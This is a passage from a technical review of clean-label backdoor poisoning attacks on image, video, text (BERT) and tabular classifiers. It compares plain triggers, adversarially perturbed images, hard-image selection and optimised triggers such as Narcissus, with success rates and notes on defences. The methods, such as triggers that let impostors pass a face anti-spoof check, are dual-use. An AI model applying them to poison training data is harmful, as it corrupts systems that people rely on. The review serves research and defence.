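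A strong enough trigger seems to reduce the variation between classes. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard trigger averaged 93.04% over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, close to its 95.72% on airplanes. SIG and LC usually perform less evenly, so results on one class are not enough to judge them.

### The experiment that would separate them

To separate the effects of trigger and perturbation, an experiment needs every combination of the two:

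| | Corner patch | Wave across the image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain base images | Patch baseline | SIG |
| Perturbed base images | LC | Perturbed images with a wave |

Comparing the rows shows what the perturbation adds for each trigger, and comparing the columns shows what the wave adds for each kind of image. The perturbation may also help one trigger more than the other. The measure of this is

$$I = \big(S_{\text{perturbed, wave}} - S_{\text{SIG}}\big) - \big(S_{\text{LC}} - S_{\text{patch}}\big)$$

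If $I$ is zero, perturbing the images adds the same number of points with either trigger. If $I$ is negative, the perturbation adds fewer points with the wave than with the other trigger, as expected if a strong wave already makes the images hard to recognise. A positive value would mean that the wave and the perturbation reinforce each other.

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial perturbations and easily learned noise can reinforce each other. At their limit of 16, the perturbations alone gained 12 points over an attack with no effect, the noise alone gained 20, and the two together gained 83. However, they optimised the noise with a model and also added the adversarial perturbations to the test images, so the result may not carry over to a fixed wave on LC's images.

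All four attacks should use the same base images, the same surrogate for the perturbations, and the same training procedure. The attacker should perturb the images first and then add the trigger. Each attack needs testing at several poison rates, because $I$ means little when some of the ASRs are close to 0% or 100%. Ideally, the experiment would compare results with and without augmentation, and would also test the triggers on a clean model to measure how many errors they cause without a backdoor.

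With ten target classes, four poison rates and three training runs for each setting, this takes

$$4 \times 10 \times 4 \times 3 = 480$$

trained models, or 960 with and without augmentation. That is a lot of training, but small CIFAR-10 networks are cheap, and BackdoorBench already covers 11,492 combinations of attack and defence.

No known study perturbs the base images as LC does and then adds the sinusoid, although someone may have run this as a side experiment. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024) omits the adversarial step from what appears to be its SIG attack because the ASR was already good without it. This is reasonable for testing a defence, but it doesn't measure what the step would have added.

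The active-learning study comes closest to the missing combination, because its attacker changes the images to make the model more uncertain and then adds the wave. Under random selection, about 10% of the poisoned images enter training with or without this optimisation, so their number is roughly constant. Fifteen rounds of optimisation did not consistently improve SIG's ASR, which fell from 24.1% to 19.9% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 19.5% to 21.6% on Fashion-MNIST and from 77.1% to 84.4% on SVHN. However, the model already misclassified these images before the optimisation, which left less room for improvement. The optimisation is also meant to increase the model's uncertainty, while LC's perturbation adds features of a wrong class that the trigger has to override.

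## Can the loss be made up without perturbing each image?

An attacker who doesn't compute adversarial perturbations can still try to make the model rely on the trigger. They can make the base images harder to classify with a simple change that doesn't require a model, such as adding random noise. They can search the target class for images that are already hard to classify and add the trigger to those. Or they can pick images at random and improve only the trigger. These approaches differ widely in how much of the lost attack success they recover, and some no longer count as non-adversarial.

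### Adding noise or mixing in another image

Turner and colleagues found that a little noise helped the attack and a lot hurt it. Their test used dog as the target class and Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel value. They published the results only as curves, so the gain is hard to quantify.

Yu and colleagues' measurements on a clean network showed that random noise disturbs a classifier much less than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. An attacker who uses noise therefore needs stronger noise, but that also wipes out the features that the network has to learn to let the trigger override.

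The attacker also has to find the right amount of noise. Turner and colleagues found the useful range by training models on images with different noise levels. An attacker who can't see the victim's model would have to guess or train their own test models, and training them would remove much of the advantage of not needing a surrogate.

Turner and colleagues' other crude method, blending the pixels of two images, also worked better than using unmodified images. They designed it for an attacker who has no generative model. Unlike noise, blending adds real features of another image, which should help if the attack works better when the trigger has other features to override. But they didn't compare the two methods directly. Blending also requires a supply of other images.

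Both methods fall between non-adversarial and adversarially perturbed attacks. The attacker doesn't optimise anything against a model, but adds more than the trigger to every base image, so neither method meets the strict definition of non-adversarial.

### Scores for finding hard images

Some natural images are already hard to classify, for example because they show an object from an odd angle. If hard images make the trigger more useful to the model, an attacker can pick those images and add only the trigger.

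To find them, the attacker usually trains a surrogate model and gives each image a score. Let $p$ be the list of probabilities that the surrogate gives to the classes, and let $y$ be the correct answer written as a list, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Common scores are:

- **Loss:** $-\log p_{\text{correct}}$, which is high when the surrogate gives the correct class a low probability.
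- **Forgetting events:** the number of times during training that the surrogate goes from classifying the image correctly to classifying it wrongly.
- **Error norm (EL2N):** $\|p - y\|_2$, the distance between the surrogate's probabilities and the correct answer.

With only two classes, the error norm is $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_{\text{correct}})$. In the earlier worked example, an image's pull on the trigger weight was $1 - p_{\text{correct}}$, so the error norm is proportional to how strongly the image would push the model towards the trigger. The norm is about 0.025 for the plain image in that example and 1.25 for the perturbed one.

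With more than two classes, the loss and the error norm can rank images differently. Suppose the surrogate gives the correct class a probability of 50%. The loss is 0.69 however the surrogate divides the other 50%, but the error norm is 0.71 if all of it goes to one wrong class and 0.53 if it is spread evenly over nine. At equal loss, the error norm is therefore higher for images that look like one particular wrong class. If Turner and colleagues are right about why loss maximisation beats interpolation, those should be the better images to poison.

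Gao and colleagues (2023) compared forgetting events with the loss and the size of the loss gradient for clean-label attacks. Forgetting events are counted over the whole course of training, while the other two scores are measured at a single moment. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports that forgetting events worked best.

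Li and colleagues mostly study dirty-label attacks. On CIFAR-10, selecting images based on forgetting events raised the average ASR over 16 training set-ups from 87.1% to 92.3%. The gain is modest, perhaps because dirty-label images already contradict their labels, so even random ones are hard enough. They also found that the benefit comes from the combination of image and trigger, so an image that works well with one trigger may not work as well with another.

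### Selection without the victim's data

A surrogate must be trained on the other classes too if it is to compute these scores, but an attacker may have images of only one class. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) looks for ways around this when the attacker is a data supplier who provides all the images of a single class and knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's model.

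They first tested whether hard images help. They ranked the images in one CIFAR-10 class by error norm and ran four SIG attacks, each poisoning 10% of the class but starting at a different level of difficulty. The ASR rose with the difficulty of the images.

They then replaced the surrogate with a feature extractor, a network that someone else has already trained on a large image collection and that turns each image into a list of numbers. Images with similar content get similar lists. The distance $d$ between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is zero when the lists point in the same direction. The score of an image $x$ is its average distance to the $k$ target-class images closest to it, $x_1$ to $x_k$:

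$$s(x) = \frac{d(x, x_1) + \dots + d(x, x_k)}{k}$$

The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores, which look least like the rest of their class. Nguyen and colleagues used $k = 50$. The score is related to how difficult an image is for a trained classifier, but doesn't measure it directly. Its correlation with the error norm was 0.50 on the class they attacked.

Their other method trains a surrogate to tell the target class apart from unrelated Tiny ImageNet images, then picks the target-class images with the highest loss.

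### Random and selected images under the same trigger

The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 victim. Within each row, the trigger and the number of images stay the same, and only the way the attacker picks the images changes. The patch is the black-and-white pattern of Turner and colleagues. The blended trigger is a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image, and the wave has the strength and frequency that Barni and colleagues used for traffic signs.

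| Trigger | Images poisoned | Random images | Selected with a pretrained network | Selected with a surrogate trained on unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 250 (5% of the class) | 30.81% | 90.01% | 82.34% |
| Patch | 500 (10%) | 45.01% | 92.14% | 80.75% |
| Patch | 1,000 (20%) | 78.28% | 99.26% | 91.37% |
| Blended | 250 | 28.94% | 47.68% | 42.99% |
| Blended | 500 | 37.55% | 60.86% | 57.29% |
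| Blended | 1,000 | 44.26% | 67.81% | 62.60% |
| Wave (SIG) | 250 | 50.28% | 81.65% | 72.93% |
| Wave (SIG) | 500 | 60.54% | 85.42% | 79.07% |
| Wave (SIG) | 1,000 | 78.45% | 90.49% | 87.18% |

The gain is largest for the patch, at 59 points with 250 images. For all three triggers, 250 images selected with the pretrained network work better than 1,000 chosen at random. Clean accuracy hardly changes.

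The pretrained network also helps when the victim is a different model, VGG-19, although it helps less with the patch. With 500 images, it raised the ASR from 78% to 90% for the patch, from 24% to 39% for the blended trigger and from 46% to 74% for the wave.

The method is weaker when the attacker has fewer images to choose from, but it still works. When the attacker could see only 1,000 images, a fifth of the class, and poisoned 250 of them with the wave, selection raised the ASR from 45% to 69%.

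Selection helped much less on traffic signs, which look very different from the photographs used to train the feature extractor. With 20% of the target class poisoned and a ResNet-18 victim, the best selection method raised the patch's ASR from 6% to 21%, and the wave's from 49% to 59%. When the poisoned images were chosen at random, the wave's ASR was nearly the same with 5% of the class poisoned as with 20%. This suggests the wave may cause some of these misclassifications without any backdoor, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report how a clean model responds to it.

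On photographs of 50 public figures, the wave's attack success rate rose from 13% to 25% when a fifth of the class was poisoned, and from 29% to 62% when half was.

Selecting which images to poison still counts as non-adversarial as defined here, because the attacker only adds a fixed trigger to natural images. But the attacker needs a model to choose the images, which makes the attack less simple, and simplicity is part of its appeal. A pretrained network is much easier to get than a surrogate, because the attacker can download one and doesn't need images from other classes. An attacker could also pick odd-looking images by eye, without a model, but Nguyen and colleagues don't test this.

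### Selection and perturbation together

Nguyen and colleagues leave the combination of selection and LC's perturbation to future work, but Guo, Tondi and Barni had already tried it on video in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection* (2022). They attacked a system that checks whether a face in front of a camera is live or recorded.

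The target class is "live", so the backdoor lets an impostor pass with a recording. The trigger multiplies the blue values in frame $j$ by

$$(1 - \Delta) + \Delta \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (j-1)}{T}\right)$$

With the training values, $\Delta = 0.07$ and $T = 2$, this leaves odd frames unchanged and lowers the blue in even frames by 14%. Guo and colleagues chose blue because the human eye is least sensitive to it.

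The attacker trains a surrogate on the victim's training data and picks the live videos that get the lowest "live" scores from the surrogate. In another version, the attacker also perturbs these videos to raise the surrogate's loss, as in LC, before adding the trigger. The training set has 410 live videos. The table gives the ASR when the trigger has the same strength in training and testing.

| Share of live videos poisoned | Random videos | Selected videos | Selected and perturbed videos |
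|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.46% | 2.18% | 2.50% |
| 20% | 2.18% | 16.63% | 5.63% |
| 30% | 2.22% | 52.37% | 63.38% |
| 40% | 1.87% | 74.75% | 80.18% |
| 50% | 6.71% | 92.83% | 89.65% |

At a poison rate of 30%, selection adds 50 points to the ASR and the perturbation adds another 11. At 20% and 50%, the perturbation lowers the ASR. With a much stronger trigger at test time, the perturbation again raises the ASR at 30%, from 79% to 99%, but lowers it at 20%, from 48% to 25%.

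Guo and colleagues suggest that a network trained on perturbed videos may learn to recognise live faces by different features, which the perturbation doesn't suppress. Chance may also contribute, because 20% of the class is only 82 videos.

The study did not test perturbation on randomly chosen videos, so it shows that perturbation adds little after selection, but not how perturbation alone compares with selection alone. Perturbation may add little because the selected videos are already hard.

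Selecting which videos to poison lowered accuracy slightly here. A clean model and the models trained with randomly chosen poisoned videos were all about 99% accurate. With 30% of the class poisoned, accuracy fell to 97.6% when the videos were selected and 96.7% when they were also perturbed. The model probably recognises the hardest live videos by the trigger and so learns less from them about difficult cases.

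The need for selection also depends on the victim's network. When Guo and colleagues attacked a different kind of video network, random poisoning worked too if the trigger was strong at test time.

### One optimised trigger for all images

The remaining approach keeps ordinary, randomly chosen images and improves the trigger. The best-known example is Narcissus, which Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, designed for an attacker who has images of the target class but not of the victim's other classes. The attacker looks for a single pattern $\delta$ that makes a surrogate more confident that target-class images belong to their class:

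$$\delta^* = \underset{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min} \sum_{x \in D_t} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta,\, t,\, \theta_{\text{sur}})$$

Here $D_t$ is the attacker's set of target-class images, $t$ is the target class and $\theta_{\text{sur}}$ are the surrogate's parameters. Narcissus lowers the loss with one pattern for all images, whereas LC raises the loss on each image separately to make its content less useful.

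This works even though it makes the poisoned images easier to classify. Zeng and colleagues argue that other attacks need so many images because their triggers are unrelated to the target class. The Narcissus trigger contains features typical of that class, so the model doesn't have to learn an entirely new association.

For CIFAR-10, they trained the surrogate on Tiny ImageNet, which shares no classes with it, then fine-tuned it briefly on images of birds, the target class. They added the trigger to 25 random bird images, which is 0.5% of the class or 0.05% of the training set. The table compares the result with attacks that use the same number of images. Each strength is the largest change to a pixel value, out of 255.

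| Attack | Trigger strength in training | Trigger strength at test time | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch baseline | 255 | 255 | 2.60% |
| Blended trigger on plain images | 51 | 51 | 1.40% |
| LC | 16 | 255 | 3.21% |
| Narcissus | 16 | 48 | 97.36% |

A dirty-label patch attack reached 88.12% with 25 images, so Narcissus did better than an attacker who could change the labels.

The comparison is uneven. Zeng and colleagues made the Narcissus trigger three times as strong at test time as in training. They point out that it is still smaller than the other triggers, but this holds only for the largest change to a single value. The Narcissus trigger covers all 3,072 values of an image, while a 3-by-3 patch replaces 27. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the two can be as large as

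$$48\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 2{,}660 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 255\sqrt{27} \approx 1{,}325$$

By this measure, the Narcissus trigger can be twice as large as the patch at test time. LC also used a much fainter trigger in training than the patch baseline did, so the 0.6-point difference between them doesn't measure what the perturbation contributes. LC hardly works with so few images anyway, as Turner and colleagues had found with 20 images.

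*COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 25 images but without strengthening the Narcissus trigger at test time. Narcissus still did far better than the older attacks, with an ASR of 47.86%, compared with 0.79% for both the patch and LC, and 0.27% for SIG. This time LC had a fully visible trigger in training. The test also targeted a different class, so not strengthening the trigger may not explain the whole drop from 97%.

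Selecting hard images also helps Narcissus, even though its trigger already fits the class. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues, again with 25 CIFAR-10 images, the attack's ASR was 13.06% with easy images, 56.16% with random ones and 89.65% with hard ones.

### Is it still a backdoor?

Narcissus is not a non-adversarial attack, because the attacker computes the trigger by following a surrogate's loss, just as LC does for its perturbations.

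A pattern that makes any image look like the target class to a surrogate may also fool a model that nobody has poisoned, so a high ASR doesn't show that the poisoning worked. Huynh and colleagues had this problem with COMBAT, their attack that trains a trigger generator and a surrogate in alternation. In an early version, the trigger had an ASR of 94.72% on a poisoned model and 91.29% on a clean one, so the poisoning contributed almost nothing. After they added a term to the generator's loss that penalises triggers that fool a clean classifier, the ASR fell to 6.60% on a clean model and rose to 97.73% on a poisoned one.

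Zeng and colleagues report an ASR of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, but don't state which trigger the test images carried, if any. That model misclassifies 4.41% of images. If those errors were spread evenly across classes, it would assign about 0.49% of images from other classes to the target class without any trigger. The reported ASR may therefore reflect only ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't rule out that the Narcissus trigger fools clean models.

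COMBAT also isn't a way to avoid perturbing each image, because its generator computes a different pattern for every one.

### How much of the gap is left?

The size of the gap varies between studies. Huynh and colleagues poisoned 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, half of the target class, and measured an ASR of 5.49% for the patch baseline, 65.69% for LC and 69.35% for SIG. Their paper is one of the few that report all three. If LC used the same patch as the baseline, the perturbation added 60 percentage points and the wave added 64, so SIG matched LC here because both improved greatly on the patch. Yet Nguyen and colleagues reached 78% with the patch on only 1,000 random images of the same class. Differences in training or patch placement may explain this, but neither paper gives enough detail to tell.

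Crude changes to the images recover part of the gap, but Turner and colleagues' curves don't support a more precise estimate.

Choosing better images to poison can probably close the whole gap at moderate poison rates. Khaddaj and colleagues' perturbed attack was 32 points ahead of their plain one at a rate of 5%. Nguyen and colleagues gained 59 points with the patch by choosing better images at 5% of the target class. With random images, they got 31% at 5% and 45% at 10%, close to Khaddaj and colleagues' 26% and 51%, which makes the comparison more reasonable. But the networks and training procedures differ, and neither study compares selected plain images with random perturbed ones.

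There is less evidence at low rates, where Turner and colleagues found the largest gap. That gap was clear with only 75 images, but Nguyen and colleagues used at least 250 when they tested a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10. They also attacked only the airplane class on that dataset, and the gain from selection could be quite different for other classes.

Optimising the trigger more than makes up for the loss, since Narcissus works with 25 images and LC does not. But the attacker still has to do an adversarial calculation, to optimise the trigger instead of perturbing each image.

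Dao and colleagues have recently gone further in the adversarial direction by perturbing each chosen image separately and leaving the trigger out of the training data. They design the perturbations so that training on the perturbed images has the same effect as training on mislabelled images with the trigger. This suits triggers that are real objects, such as sunglasses, which look different in every photograph and so give the model no fixed pattern to memorise. The attacker needs the victim's training data and must know the model's architecture.

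Yang and colleagues' 2026 checkerboard trigger is the strongest evidence that an attacker can make up the loss and remain non-adversarial. Its success rate of 95.72% with 20 CIFAR-10 images is about as high as that of Narcissus in its original test, and it uses a fainter trigger, no surrogate model and no image selection. However, the figure comes from the paper that introduced the attack. Narcissus's success rate fell by half when another group tested it under different conditions, so the checkerboard also needs an independent test.

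## Does the gap appear outside small image datasets?

The gap between plain and perturbed attacks appears clearly in text, where two groups have put the same trigger into ordinary and adversarially altered sentences. Both forms failed when researchers tested them on larger photographs and on generated training images, so those results can't show a gap. The main study on tabular data compares a plain clean-label attack only with a dirty-label one, so it measures the effect of keeping the labels correct rather than the effect of leaving out the perturbation. Guo, Tondi and Barni tested perturbation in their video attack, but only on videos that the attacker had already selected for being hard.

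### Plain and altered sentences with the same trigger

Adversarial perturbations of text usually replace whole words, because an attacker can't change a word slightly as they can a pixel. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (Gupta and Krishna, 2023) uses BertAttack, an existing algorithm that swaps words for plausible substitutes until a classifier misclassifies the text. In one of the paper's examples, replacing "extravagant" with "extreme" in a positive phrase from a film review makes the classifier label it negative. The attacker then inserts the rare token "cf" as the trigger and keeps the positive label. The plain attack inserts the same token into the original phrase.

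Gupta and Krishna tested three tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative. In MNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in Enron, it classifies emails as spam or not spam. The victim was BERT, a widely used language model, and the surrogate was a related model, RoBERTa. For two of the tasks, they downloaded a surrogate that someone else had already trained.

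The table shows how many poisoned examples it takes to reach an ASR close to 100%, and the accuracy on clean text at that point.

| Dataset | Examples needed, dirty-label | Examples needed, plain clean-label | Clean accuracy, plain | Clean accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Under 300 | Almost 3,000 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| MNLI | Under 300 | 1,500 | 84.3% | 84.4% |
| Enron | Under 300 | Over 10,000 | 52.5% | 99.3% |

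Gupta and Krishna published the results for altered text as curves. They state that altering the text reduces the number of examples needed to as little as a fifth, although they describe the improvement as an order of magnitude in a figure caption. The two estimates from CIFAR-10 were about 2 and more than 17, so a factor of five falls between them. With roughly as many examples as the dirty-label attack needs, the altered attack had a high ASR, while the plain attack's ASR was below 60%.

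On Enron, the plain attack has no useful poison rate, because by the time it works reliably, the spam filter is right only about half the time. The patch baseline had a similar problem on CIFAR-10 once it left no clean images in the target class, but the cause here is different. Gupta and Krishna keep the original texts when they add the poisoned ones, so the training set gains more than 10,000 "not spam" emails. They blame the resulting severe class imbalance for the loss of accuracy.

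Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Kallima*, made the same kind of comparison with a different way of altering the text. They train several surrogates and rank the words of each text by how much the surrogates depend on them. If $f_j(x)$ is the probability that surrogate $j$ gives to the correct class, the importance of word $w_i$ is

$$I(w_i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big[f_j(x) - f_j(x_{\setminus w_i})\big]$$

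where $k$ is the number of surrogates and $x_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text with that word masked. The attacker replaces important words with substitutes that BERT suggests. The surrogates don't have to get the altered text wrong, as long as they become less confident in the correct class.

Chen and colleagues report that, with a rare word as the trigger and the same poison rate, the altered attack had an ASR of 98.79%, 42.58% above the plain baseline. If they mean percentage points, the baseline was about 56%, similar to Gupta and Krishna's results. However, they give the 98.79% figure as an example from experiments with four triggers and three datasets, and they may have picked a favourable one.

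Altering text can also make it read unnaturally, which success rates don't measure. One of Chen and colleagues' poisoned reviews changes "gets the tone just right" to "gets the hue just correct" and also contains the phrase "in the halfway of sad". The label is still correct, but a careful reader would notice the strange wording. The plain attack, by comparison, adds only an odd token.

### Choosing hard texts instead

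Some of the altered attack's gain could also come from the choice of texts rather than the changes to them. Gupta and Krishna's method calls for texts that the surrogate misclassifies after BertAttack's substitutions, and BertAttack probably succeeds most easily on texts that were already close to the decision boundary.

Kirci and Gursoy tested how much the choice of which texts to poison matters on its own. They trained a BERT surrogate on the training data and added the trigger to the target-class texts with the lowest target-class probability under that surrogate. They compared this with random selection for four triggers (a fixed sentence, rare words, a biblical style and a fixed sentence structure), three datasets and four victim models. They poisoned 2% of the training set, or about 4% of the target class when the two classes are equally common.

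Across all 48 combinations, selection raised the average ASR from 42.2% to 67.7%. But this overstates the benefit, because some models seem to have failed to train. In six combinations, random selection gave an ASR of exactly zero and a clean accuracy of either 86.0% or 49.9%. A model that gives every text the same non-target label would produce these numbers. The same thing seems to have happened once with selected texts. Without these seven combinations, the averages are 49% and 69%, so the gain falls from 25 points to 21.

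The remaining gain also depends heavily on the dataset:

| Dataset | Combinations left | Random texts | Hardest texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 16 | 38% | 77% |
| SST2 (single sentences from reviews) | 15 | 51% | 65% |
| HateSpeech (short comments) | 10 | 63% | 63% |

On HateSpeech, the whole improvement comes from the runs that seem to have failed. The effect is large on IMDB, where the ASR rose from 6.5% to 93.9% with BERT as the victim and rare words as the trigger. This may be because the reviews are long. They average 234 words, about twelve times as many as the texts in the other datasets, so an ordinary review contains plenty of evidence for its label and an extra token does little to help the model predict it.

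Selection hardly helped when the victim was an LSTM, an older type of network that Kirci and Gursoy trained from scratch. The attack's average ASR was 58% with random texts and 61% with selected ones. The texts that are hard for the BERT surrogate may not be the ones that are hard for the LSTM. A network trained from scratch may also learn the trigger before the content, even from easy texts.

Kirci and Gursoy didn't test adversarially altered texts, so their results don't measure the gap. But the results suggest that an attacker can close much of it on long texts, as the selection experiments on CIFAR-10 suggested for images.

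### Larger photographs

In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) used 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 500 training images per class. They ran two dirty-label attacks, WaNet and ISSBA, without changing any labels. WaNet slightly warps the image, and ISSBA uses a neural network to hide a faint pattern in it. They poisoned 80% of the target class, or 400 images (0.8% of the training set).

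They later ran the two dirty-label originals with the same number of poisoned images, along with LC and two other attacks. They repeated all of this on photographs of 20 people, again poisoning 80% of the target class. The table gives the ASR for two victim networks.

| Attack | Labels | ImageNet, VGG-16 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Faces, VGG-16 | Faces, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Changed | 76.42% | 40.82% | 71.90% | 29.25% |
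| WaNet | Kept | 2.16% | 0.96% | 14.45% | 9.90% |
| ISSBA | Changed | 1.46% | 1.78% | 9.15% | 8.75% |
| ISSBA | Kept | 0.90% | 0.90% | 4.70% | 4.15% |
| LC | Kept | 0.72% | 0.82% | 4.55% | 4.55% |
| One adversarial pattern for all images | Kept | 16.28% | 19.06% | 46.40% | 55.90% |
| Style or hairstyle as the trigger | Kept | 66.44% | 59.28% | 78.15% | 80.60% |

If the ASR counts all test images, a trigger with no effect would score about 1% on ImageNet and 5% on the faces. Both clean-label versions therefore failed on ImageNet. Keeping the labels made a large difference to WaNet but almost none to ISSBA, which barely worked on ImageNet even with changed labels.

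LC failed too, even though it perturbs its images. Yang and colleagues had also found that LC and SIG both had success rates close to zero on 100 ImageNet classes. So perturbing the base images doesn't guarantee success on larger photographs, and these experiments can't show how much perturbation helps when the attack works.

LC's small trigger may be part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues put a 6-by-6 square in each corner of a 128-by-128 image, which covers

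$$\frac{4 \times 36}{16{,}384} \approx 0.9\%$$

of its area. Four 3-by-3 squares on a CIFAR-10 image cover 3.5%. The ImageNet models had also already trained on the full ImageNet collection, so they could recognise the classes before they saw the trigger and had less reason to use it. But this can't be the only reason, because the face models trained from scratch and LC failed on those as well.

Another of their experiments suggests that LC's perturbation may have been too weak. They perturbed every training image by up to 8 out of 255, the same limit they used for LC, and trained new models on them. Accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 86.0% to 83.9% for VGG-16 and from 79.8% to 75.7% for ResNet-18. Networks can still learn the classes from images perturbed this much, so the victim may have learned the content of the 400 perturbed images in the target class instead of relying on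 the trigger.

WaNet and ISSBA are also poor stand-ins for the non-adversarial attack, because they change the pixels differently in each image. Zhu and colleagues showed that this makes a trigger harder to learn than a fixed one. When they applied the pattern from one image to all of them, the ASR rose, by more than 30 points at low poison rates.

With a stronger warping trigger, clean-label WaNet reached 60% on ResNet-18, but the images became visibly distorted. Amplifying ISSBA's pattern by a factor of eight brought it to only 1.5%.

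The last row of the table is Zhu and colleagues' own attack, which repaints the photographs in the style of an oil painting or gives the faces purple hair. It doesn't meet the strict definition of non-adversarial, because it needs an image-editing model and its changes differ between images. But it doesn't perturb the images to raise a classifier's loss, and it still does far better than LC. On these larger photographs, as on CIFAR-10, the choice of trigger can matter more than whether the base images are perturbed.

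### Generated training images

People with few training images sometimes use a generative model to make more. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* tests attacks that poison these generated images. It uses Stable Diffusion to make four new images from each original. Its six datasets are small, and three, including a reduced CIFAR-10, have 100 original images per class.

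The attacker poisons 20% of the target class. Without generated data, a class of 100 images has 20 poisoned images. Generated data increases the class to 500 images, so the attacker poisons 100. The table shows the ASR averaged over the six datasets.

| Attack | Original images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on plain images | 5.96% | 7.21% |
| LC | 2.43% | 1.81% |
| Narcissus | 25.31% | 18.35% |
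| COMBAT | 22.70% | 7.86% |

The experiment includes both forms of attack but can't reveal a gap between them. The plain patch scores slightly higher than LC in both columns, but both attacks essentially fail, and models trained on so few images make many ordinary mistakes, some of which count as successes. The plain patch was also 5 by 5 pixels, which may not match the size of LC's patch.

The attacks that optimise their triggers start higher and lose more. The paper explains this with Yu and colleagues' condition that the trigger should make a clean model fail to recognise the target class. With the trigger added, a clean model's average confidence in the correct class across ten ImageNet classes was 0.33 for original images and 0.45 for generated ones. The generated images kept more recognisable content, so a model could classify them with less reliance on the trigger.

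This explanation fits the ImageNet result but not the one on Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where the confidence barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.30. COMBAT's ASR on Pets still fell from 18% to 4%, and Narcissus's from 32% to 11%. Something else must also weaken these attacks on generated images.

The paper's own attack averages 71.74%. It changes the generator's internal representation of each poisoned image, using settings optimised on a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim. An attack can therefore succeed on generated data, but the paper doesn't show that a non-adversarial attack can.

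### Tables of data

A plain clean-label attack often works well on tabular data. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, changed a single value in some rows of the target class and didn't optimise the trigger. They tested three transformers on four datasets, and the ASR was above 90% in most cases.

They compare this attack with a dirty-label one, but the two poison rates have different denominators. The dirty-label rate is a share of the training set, while the clean-label rate is a share of the target class. On CovType, a dataset about forest cover, the target class has only 6,075 of roughly 370,000 training rows. For a model called TabNet, the dirty-label attack needed a rate of 0.01% and the clean-label attack needed nearly 2%. That looks like a factor of 200, but in rows it is 37 against 121, so keeping the labels costs a factor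 of about

$$\frac{121}{37} \approx 3.3$$

Pleiter and colleagues also tested two datasets with only two classes each, HIGGS (particle physics) and LOAN (loan repayments). On both, the clean-label attack reached roughly the same ASR as the dirty-label attack but needed twice the poison rate. If the rates have the same denominators as for CovType and the target class is about half of the data, the two attacks poison about the same number of rows.

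The trigger probably explains much of this success. It sets one column to a value above the real maximum by 10% of the column's range, so no clean row contains it. It also overwrites part of the row's content. On CovType, a clean model predicts class 6 for nearly any row with a very high elevation, but the attacker's target is class 4. A clean model therefore misclassifies nearly all target-class rows when elevation is the trigger, an effect LC needs a separate perturbation to achieve. However, an attacker would have to know which column has this effect, and Pleiter and colleagues ranked the columns using models trained on clean data.

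The attack was less reliable on datasets with more than two classes. On these, it did not reach a satisfactory ASR against SAINT, the transformer that was hardest to attack. XGBoost, which uses decision trees, learned the trigger slowly on CovType, where the ASR reached 83%. Pleiter and colleagues didn't test whether first altering the other columns to make these rows harder to classify would have helped.

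## Which kind of attack is easier to detect and remove?

The non-adversarial attack survives some defences better than the adversarially perturbed one, but neither is easier to detect and remove in every case. Khaddaj and colleagues tested both against the same five defences. Two defences removed almost all of the perturbed attack's success but left between a third and a half of the non-adversarial attack's. The researchers' own defence, also among the five, nearly eliminated both.

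### Ranking images by loss

Turner and colleagues also tested LC against the loss-based filter that had exposed relabelled images. The airplane class contained 300 poisoned images, but most of the 20 images with the highest loss were clean. Among the 20 poisoned images with the highest loss, they found none that were clearly mislabelled.

Turner and colleagues don't report how many perturbed images the filter ranks near the top. The number is probably higher than chance, because the perturbation often raises the loss of other models too. But a reviewer who looks at one of these images will see a correct label, so only the trigger or some odd distortion could reveal the tampering.

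They didn't run the filter on the patch baseline. A small corner patch leaves the content intact, so the loss should be about the same as for any other image of the class. If so, with 300 poisoned images among 50,000, the 300 images with the highest loss would contain about

$$300 \times \frac{300}{50{,}000} = 1.8$$

poisoned ones, which is no better than a random draw. A strong wave might raise the loss somewhat. An attacker who picks the hardest natural images loses this advantage, because those images have a high loss even before the attacker adds the trigger. They are still genuine photographs with correct labels, though.

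Another method, anti-backdoor learning (ABL), sets aside the images with the lowest loss early in training, on the assumption that a trigger is easier to learn than ordinary content. It then makes the model unlearn them. Wu and colleagues tested ABL against LC on CIFAR-10. When 5% of the training set was poisoned, which is half of the target class, none of the 500 images set aside was poisoned. A random choice would have included about 25, so the model must have learned the perturbed images more slowly than average early in training. When the whole class was poisoned, all 500 images set aside were poisoned.

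Plain images might be easier for ABL to find, because the model can learn them quickly from their content as well as from the trigger. Wu and colleagues added a wave to every image of the target class and found that the model fitted these images faster when the wave was stronger. But they don't report how many such images ABL finds when only part of the class is poisoned.

### What a person can see

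Leaving out the perturbation hardly helps an attacker hide from a human reviewer when the trigger is the usual black-and-white patch. Both forms of the attack include the patch, which is far more noticeable than LC's perturbation.

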